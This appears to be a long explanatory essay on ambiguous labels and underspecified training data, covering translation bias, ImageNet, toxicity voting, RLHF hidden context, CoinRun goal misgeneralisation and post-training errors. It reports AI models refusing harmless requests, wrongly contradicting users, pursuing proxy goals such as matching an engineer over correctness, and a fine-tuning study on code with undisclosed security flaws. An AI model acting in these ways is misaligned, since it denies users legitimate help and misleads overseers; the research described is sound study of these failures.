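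Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They compiled 1,827 sentences that mention occupations without revealing anyone's gender, then translated them into Spanish and French with a range of systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. Overall, the translations systematically favored masculine forms. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, found the same bias in English-to-Italian translations by two smaller, older models. In one of their examples, a single sentence uses both a feminine and a masculine adjective for the same person.

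Murillo and colleagues also compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country, which can show whether a system exaggerates a real imbalance. If 70% of the nurses in the training text are women, a system that always chooses the most likely form will use the feminine for every nurse. But a system that matched the employment figures exactly would still be guessing each person's gender, and by the earlier arithmetic it would be right only 58% of the time.

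### One label for a picture of many things

Labels can be ambiguous too. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, although many photographs show objects from several of its 1,000 categories. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of the 50,000 photographs used for testing needed more than one label. A photograph's label usually depended on the words ImageNet's builders had typed into a search engine to find it. If they had searched for "desktop computer", that became the label, even if a monitor filled the picture.

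A model that recognised everything in a picture would have no principled way to choose between correct labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used new labels, several per picture where necessary, to work out how well such a model could do. Of the pictures labelled "desktop computer", 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models then available matched it 71.1% of the time.

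The leading models must have learned something about how the labels were produced. Perhaps photographs found by searching for desktop computers are framed a little differently from those found by searching for monitors. The models also beat random choice on other ambiguous categories, including pairs that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such patterns in the labelling.

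Volkov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When scored against their new labels, which accept any correct object, models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 percentage points in accuracy. Multimodal language models, which were less likely to learn ImageNet's particular labelling patterns, gained 5 to 6 points. Ambiguity does not explain all of these gains, because the new labels also corrected clear mistakes in about 12% of the pictures.

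### What annotators mean by "toxic"

Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, trained on comments that annotators have marked as toxic or offensive. Annotators can apply those words differently. One may mark any comment that contains a swear word, while another may mark only comments that attack somebody.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on how this affects African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was missing context, as with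 "PCI".

In a later study by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the annotators' race made no difference to how they rated the dialect.

Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by majority vote. This works well against random slips, as the example of the thousand files showed, but it also removes real differences in meaning. Suppose 30% of all potential annotators would call a certain comment toxic. The majority will call it toxic 22% of the time with three annotators, 16% with five and 8% with eleven. The more annotators the builders use, the more reliably the comment is labeled "not toxic", the same label given to a comment that nobody would call toxic.

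The vote may have discarded an error or a correct label, depending on why people disagreed. The majority was right if the 30% misunderstood a dialect, but wrong if only the 30% recognised a coded insult. Storing all the votes instead of just the winner would let a model learn that 30% disagreed, but not why they disagreed.

### Zeros and blanks

A zero in a database can mean that the quantity is zero, that nobody knows it, or that nobody asked for it. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen meant that the patient had not had the test, and the model associated it with lower risk.

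Suppose 1,000 patients have a zero in the field for cigarettes per day. Of these, 700 said that they don't smoke, and 2% of them later develop a lung disease. Nobody asked the other 300, many of whom arrived as emergencies, and 10% of them develop the disease. That makes 14 + 30 = 44 cases, so a model given only the zero will assign all 1,000 patients a risk of 4.4%. This estimate is calibrated for the whole group, but it is more than twice the risk of the non-smokers and less than half that of the patients who weren't asked.

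A separate code for "not asked" fixes this if somebody still knows which zeros meant "not asked". However, a model can then learn from the staff's habits, as the pneumonia model did from missing tests. Without that code, the 4.4% would be wrong for every zero at a hospital where the staff ask everyone, because all the zeros there belong to non-smokers.

### Raters with different aims

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A scoring model learns from these choices to score answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Raters may have different needs, tastes or instructions, but the scoring model usually receives only the question and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in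 *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the scoring model's input "hidden context".

They prove that the standard method then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which an option does well if it beats the others often. With n options, the Borda count of option a is

(1/n) × Σ P(a rater prefers a to b)

where the sum runs over all options b. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often.

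One of their examples is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Some students would benefit from hearing about the Pell Grant, which helps people with low incomes, but most of the chatbot's users come from richer families. Suppose the chatbot can give three answers, with the following values for each kind of student.

| Answer about | Value to the richer 80% | Value to the poorer 20% | Comparisons won against the other two | Average value |
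|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 3 | 3 | 90% | 3.0 |
| Deadlines | 2 | 2 | 40% | 2.0 |
| The Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 20% | 4.8 |

Every rater prefers essay writing to deadlines, and 80% prefer it to the grant, so it wins 90% of its comparisons. The grant comes last although its average value is the highest. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so the 20 counts no more than a 4 would. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone. The standard method recovers the order when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but here the hidden context mainly affects one option.

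The Borda count also differs from simple majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to each of the others, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, because nobody ranks B last. The 60% could make A win by falsely ranking C above B. B would then win 40% of its comparisons and C 50%, while A would still win 60%. Raters who understand the method may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

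Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a scoring model trained on all of them gets no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested scoring models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

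The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary questions, so it was not a real alternative. The researchers instead trained models to output a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the ratings conflicted, and then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The better of two versions ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard model's. These figures describe only how the scoring models ranked answers, as the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models.

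### Do language models notice ambiguity?

Unlike most classifiers, a chatbot can ask what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was who played Annie, a part that different actresses had in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

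The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may have been a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested newer models on a harder kind of ambiguity. The models had to turn plain-English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A request for "the average rental price per day" of some films has two reasonable readings. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the average of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $1.50. Both queries run without an error, so a user who doesn't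 read SQL won't know which one the model produced.

The researchers built 204 sets of three requests, one for each of two readings and one that could mean either. They told the models to state any important assumption and to add queries for other readings that the request supported. The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. The table shows how often each model gave both readings for the ambiguous request, counting only the sets in which it had answered both specific requests correctly.

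| Model | Gave both readings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models could compute both answers, so lack of ability does not explain these results. They could also tell an open request from a clear one, since they almost never described the choice as open when the wording had settled it. They did best on choices that the wording hinted at and worst on ties, where several rows shared the top value and a query could return one of them or all of them. No model gave both readings in more than one of the 22 sets with ties.

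A standard test would not have revealed the problem, because it accepts only the reading its builders intended. One question in BIRD, a widely used set of test questions, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The official answer is 2,260, reached by counting an account once for every matching transaction. Counting each account only once gives 55. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, the four models' accuracy was 25% against the official answers and 57% when Xu and colleagues accepted either reading.

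A model can only offer a reading that it has learned. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one of the films has no ambiguity to clarify. They found that larger and more capable models could produce more of the valid answers to such questions, though even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

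Training can make models ask clarifying questions more often. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of deliberately vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear combined. Programming agents still have trouble judging when to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that generates several programs and asks about their differences produces many unnecessary ones.

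### When it is reasonable not to ask

Nearly every sentence is ambiguous to someone determined to misread it, and an assistant that asked about everything would be useless. If a question always resolves the ambiguity, it is worth asking when

(chance of choosing the wrong reading) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of the question)

If a term has one meaning 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, asking which is meant is worthwhile only when a wrong answer would do more than 3.3 times as much harm as the interruption. A wrong guess about which *Jungle Book* a user meant wastes a few seconds, because the user will see the mistake and say so. Misreading "PCI" in a medical record can do far more harm, and the patient may never see the mistake.

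The choice between readings often doesn't change the answer. Xu and colleagues found 664 ambiguous BIRD questions for which they could write a query using the other reading. On the actual data, only 156 of these questions (23%) had a different answer. Asking the user which reading they meant would have wasted their time on the other 508.

An assistant can also answer each reading of an ambiguous request instead of asking which one the user meant. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible readings with an answer to each. They rewarded the models for covering the valid readings of an ambiguous request and for not adding extra readings to a clear one. Xu and colleagues' own method first decides whether a request is ambiguous, then runs a query for each reading and shows identical results only once. In simulated conversations,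 it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. Answering every reading works well when the answers are short, but a programming agent would need a lot of computation to write every version of a large program. A classifier that screens thousands of comments an hour has nobody to ask when a comment is ambiguous.

Even where guessing the meaning takes less effort on average than asking, that effort is unevenly spread among users. If 30% of users mean the second reading and the system always picks the first, those users have to make all the corrections, and a woman whose job title is always given in the masculine has to make the same correction every time. Remembering her first correction would take less effort than asking her again.

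## What does a model learn when its data fit more than one rule?

A dataset can fit more than one rule even when every label is clear and correct. Suppose a grower trains a machine to identify ripe tomatoes using a variety that turns red and soft as it ripens.

| Tomato | Colour | Feel | Label | Answer by colour | Answer by feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | soft | ripe | ripe | ripe |
| 2 | red | soft | ripe | ripe | ripe |
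| 3 | green | firm | unripe | unripe | unripe |
| 4 | green | firm | unripe | unripe | unripe |
| New variety | green | soft | none | unripe | ripe |

Both rules give the right answer for all four training examples. They would also be right about a million more tomatoes of this variety, including any the grower held back for testing. They give different answers only when colour and feel conflict, as in a variety that stays green when ripe. The dataset is underspecified, because nothing in it favours one rule over the other. Waterbirds, by contrast, had 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, which counted against the background rule.

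Something other than the data must then settle what the machine does with the new variety. Write red and soft as 1, and green and firm as −1. A simple model multiplies colour by a weight a and feel by a weight b, and answers "ripe" if the sum is above zero. Colour and feel are equal in every training example, so the labels affect only a + b. Each training step also changes both weights by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them where it started. For a soft green tomato, the sum is

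b − a

so the answer depends only on the random weights that the computer started with. If a began at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the machine will call every soft green tomato unripe. If they began the other way round, it will call every one ripe. Either way, it will be perfectly consistent.

The numbers the grower uses to record the features also affect the result. If red is 2 and green is −2, while feel stays at 1 and −1, each training step changes the color weight, a, twice as much as the feel weight, b. A model that starts with both weights at zero ends with a = 2b, so the sum for a soft green tomato is −2a + b = −3b. Training makes b positive, so this choice of units leads the model to classify the tomato as unripe.

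Forecasters face the same difficulty early in an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that forecasters can learn only this difference from early case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 4.5%. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with other information, such as measurements of the virus in patients.

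### The same training with a different seed

A network's starting weights come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the seed or similarly minor details. They compared the models on ordinary examples held back from training and then on stress tests, each of which probes one kind of behaviour.

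| Task | Number of models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings | Correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with the share of women in an occupation |
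| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.51 with the share of women in an occupation |

The two language tasks used BERT, an early language model. For the stress test on similarity, the researchers took sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and measured how much closer a model rated them to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They compared this gap with American employment figures for each occupation. A model that did not associate occupations with gender would show no correlation.

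A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have considered these models interchangeable. Picking the highest-scoring one would hardly have helped, since scores on the ordinary test were at best weakly related to scores on the stress tests. The results also show that a model can do well on these tasks without relying strongly on gender.

In the X-ray networks, recognising the hospital raised the score on ordinary tests, and removing a cue of that kind lowers accuracy. When several rules fit equally well, however, a builder may be able to rule out a bad one without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found a likely case in a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions became worse when they shifted the recorded times by a fixed number of hours and removed some blood tests, and the size of the drop varied among 15 versions of the model. But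 in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

Some of the differences between seeds may be chance. The researchers also trained ten models to classify skin conditions and checked their accuracy on four skin types. For one type, the models varied in accuracy more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). With four types, though, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. But changing the seed alters training only slightly, so these experiments probably found only some of the rules that the data allowed.

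### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

The tomato rules disagree only about a new variety. Models that make mistakes can also disagree about ordinary cases, even when they are equally accurate, because they may be wrong about different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two features. The table shows the four most accurate models that use a weighted sum.

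| Features | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each model gets 75 cases right, but any two of them disagree about 50. Marx and colleagues call such conflicts predictive multiplicity and measure them in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the builder swapped the chosen model for a single rival of about the same accuracy. Here it is 50%. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one such rival gives a different answer. Here it is 100%, because every prediction is contradicted by at least one rival.

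Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Less accurate models can therefore disagree more. On ProPublica's COMPAS records, the best weighted-sum model for predicting re-arrest was wrong 32.7% of the time. Among models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, Marx and colleagues found one that disagreed with the best model on 17% of predictions. For 44% of people, at least one of these models contradicted the best model's prediction. For models predicting re-arrest for violent crime, that share was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among Caucasians.

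These figures come from a search for any rival model that would change a prediction, including models that builders would be unlikely to produce. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 models with ordinary software, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, also found less conflict than the worst case allows. In data on more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which has used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, models with similar accuracy agreed substantially more often than the theoretical minimum.

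Even rare conflicts between equally accurate models matter to a person who is refused a loan. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the bank can't truthfully say that its data required the refusal or that its model is the more accurate one. The reason it gives may also depend on which model it chose, since another could refuse the same applicant for a different reason. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites an earlier name for this problem, a "crisis of justifiability". The bank does need some rule for deciding who gets a loan, but that need doesn't justify this particular rule.

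Two models can make the same yes-or-no decisions but estimate very different risks for the same person. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one such model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender who sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different rates depending on the model.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that organisations using a system be told which individuals receive conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo go further and give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. This resolves every conflict in the prisoner's favour, but the combined system flags only people whom all the models flag, so it misses at least as many reoffenders as any single model. An outside audit had already criticised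 RisCanvi for missing too many reoffenders.

Conflicting model scores don't always change decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models had similar accuracy but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score triggered an automatic decision. If a lender approved loans by score alone, whether an applicant got a loan could depend on which model the lender used.

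### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. The agent's data are its own experiences, which can also fit more than one rule.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

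In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

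The agent was still competent but had the wrong aim. "Aim" here describes behaviour, since the experiment doesn't show that the agent contained anything like a plan or a wish. The researchers separately counted levels in which an agent died or got stuck as failures of capability. They argue that a capable agent with the wrong aim may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes.

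An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's two parts learned different wrong rules from the same rewards. The actor, which chooses moves, learned to run right. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave high values to positions at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values to those just before the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the actor kept it running right, through the wall and away from the position that the critic valued most.

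When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that it was not always at the end, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Defining ambiguity and misgeneralisation

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of goal-environment ambiguity and goal misgeneralisation. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same behaviour is best for both. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it behaves optimally for the intended goal in training, but in new situations behaves optimally for another goal and very badly for the intended one.

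In symbols, let U be the reward for the intended goal and Ũ the reward for the other. A policy π is a way of choosing actions, and σ is a distribution of situations, such as CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. Write Opt(U, σ) for the set of policies with the highest expected U under σ. If S is the set of training distributions, the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ when

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

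Let Γ(σ) be the policy that the agent follows under σ, and let S̃ be a set of new distributions. The agent misgeneralises on S̃ if

1. Γ(σ) is in Opt(U, σ) for every σ in S, and
2. for σ in S̃, Γ(σ) is in Opt(Ũ, σ), but its expected U is far below the highest possible.

In CoinRun, U rewards touching the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the end of the level. CoinRun doesn't fit the definition exactly, because the definition requires the best possible play and the real agent sometimes died.

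Friedl and colleagues then prove that if an environment is ambiguous between two goals that diverge substantially elsewhere, and training may produce any agent that is optimal in that environment, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralises. This is because an agent that follows Ũ everywhere is also optimal by U during training, so the rewards cannot rule it out.

Their main concern is honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes, the data fit both "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the engineer would give". The two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in the training labels, the data favor the wrong goal, because copying the engineer now matches the labels better than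 being correct does. The labels are then an imperfect proxy for correctness, as the cost of a patient's care is for medical need.

### When the simplest rule is the intended one

Real training is more likely to produce some agents than others, even when they score equally well. Networks tend to learn easy features first, so one might argue that a bias toward simple rules determines which agent results, and that the result is good because people usually want something simple.

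The rule "ripe if red, except on the first Tuesday of next year" fits the grower's tomatoes as well as "ripe if red" does, and so do countless other contrived rules. A preference for simplicity excludes them, and without some preference of this kind nobody could learn from examples.

The preference for simpler rules does harm, however, when the unintended rule is the simpler one. In CoinRun, an agent can run right without recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds, so the preference apparently determined which rule the agents learned, and it was the wrong one. In the experiments with BERT, the preference did not determine how much the models relied on gender, which varied widely.

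What counts as simple also depends on the learner. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Both choices were consistent with the training rewards, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would therefore have had no warning during training that it would favour colour.

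The order of training can also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which agents learned one goal and then another. When the goals shared a feature, such as a colour or shape, reversing the order could significantly change what the agents preferred after training. A general preference for simple rules doesn't explain why the same two goals led to different results. Order may matter for language models too, since developers fine-tune them after earlier training.

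The simplest rule that fits the training examples is most likely to be the intended one when those examples contradict every simpler rule. A few contradicting examples may not be enough to make training reject a wrong rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training in which the intended goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the levels. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that accepts any result within ε of the best average may therefore accept this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. The proof shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, including such levels made a large difference even when they were 2% of the total.

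Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin then meets more and more levels where the coin is somewhere else. They prove that an agent within ε of the best solution to this harder problem is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing versions of the method were better than ordinary training at preventing the agent from learning the wrong goal, though not always. The method needs levels where the goals differ and a reward that is correct on those levels, and a grower with only one variety of tomato has neither.

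## How do language models learn lessons nobody meant to teach?

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, partly by fine-tuning it on examples of requests and good answers. They usually combine many datasets, each made for one purpose, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting users' mistakes. Each dataset shows a behaviour but rarely shows where that behaviour should stop, so the mixture is underspecified, like the grower's data on ripe tomatoes.

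*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in which a model links a behaviour to an incidental feature of the dataset that demonstrated it. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply contains the right sum, so poor arithmetic can't explain the error.

Haiku rejected most small sums in this form, but the wording made a large difference. The researchers tried each version of another sum 20 times.

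| Question | How often Haiku answered "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7, correct? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in these wordings, and they did not trace the error to Haiku's training data. Examples that reward contradicting the user could plausibly have caused it, but this is a guess. To find causes, the researchers turned to Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 has released all of Tülu 3's training data, including about 940,000 prompts used for fine-tuning.

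### Formal words and unwanted code

The researchers built a tool called TURF to trace a bad answer to the training examples that may have caused it. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Software then sorts the prompt descriptions by meaning into 25,000 groups.

TURF first has one language model describe a bad answer without being told what is wrong with it. A second model then picks the descriptions that best explain the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 closest descriptions of training answers, then finds the most common features of the corresponding prompts. If the prompt that caused the failure shares one of those features, that feature is the suspected trigger.

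Tülu sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in the prompts behind 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

Another trigger was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appeared in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu's mathematics datasets but only 0.07% of those in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu cannot run Python, so it sometimes invented the library's output.

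The researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tülu's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. Later training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems had not removed this behaviour.

A model's test score can depend on the style of the questions. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu's data extraction exercises, which ask for brief answers. Tülu's answers became 70% shorter on average, often dropping the step-by-step reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, barely changed on the same questions.

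Very few examples can be enough to teach a model an unintended lesson. Only 220 of Tülu's 940,000 training prompts taught it that Ai2 had made it, yet it sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. Presumably the data contained little else about who makes language models.

### Who invented the lightning rod?

One of Tülu's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge users' false assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu learned to deny these claims, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Denying every such claim fitted the training examples just as well as checking whether each one was true.

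A match found by TURF is only a correlation, so the researchers tested for causation by training new models on changed data. Using fewer of the false-invention examples, or adding examples that correctly accepted true inventions, made the models deny fewer true inventions. They still rejected more than 90% of the false ones in every case, so learning to reject false inventions did not depend on learning to deny true ones. Removing the wider dataset also reduced denials of true inventions, which suggests that its other examples had strengthened the habit.

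Tülu often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with the harmless phrase "I hope it is correct", as did 93% of the training answers to such problems. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the training data and trained new models on the edited data, those models never used it, so the phrase could not have come from the earlier training on general text.

The versions of Tülu with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all fine-tuned on the same examples, and even the largest learned the accidental links that the researchers tested, as did the other two. Further post-training strengthened some of the links and weakened others, so its effect was hard to predict.

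### What a search for failures can measure

Murray and colleagues found many of these errors with a second tool, SURF, which needs no access to a model's training data. It starts with a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a long list of features that a prompt might have. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five random features, and the model under test answers them. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how clearly it shows the failure. In the next round, SURF is more likely to pick features from the highest-scoring prompts.

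The table shows the share of the final 75 results that were real failures, for two of the five kinds the researchers looked for.

| Model | Wrongly contradicted the user | Refused a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% |

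These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. With typical settings, SURF tries 360 prompts per round for 5 to 15 rounds in each of 15 parallel searches, or 27,000 to 81,000 prompts in total, and keeps the 75 worst results. A score of 100% means that the search found at least 75 failures, and a low score may only mean that it missed the prompts that cause them.

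The failures were repeatable, though. The researchers took 45 of the top prompts from each search, rephrased each one in 20 ways, and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate for the rephrased prompts was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording.

Some of the refusals resemble those caused by words with double meanings. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming task, apparently because it involved invoices and vouchers. Opus 4.5 made a different kind of mistake when a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room. It treated the message as a riddle about a donkey.

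The Claude models failed much less often when the researchers gave them Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions the company uses in its own apps. People using those apps probably see fewer of these errors than programmers who use the models without such instructions. Almost any surrounding text may help, since Tülu denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were also denials.

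### Insecure code and harmful advice

In all these cases, the model misapplied a behaviour from its training data. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw.

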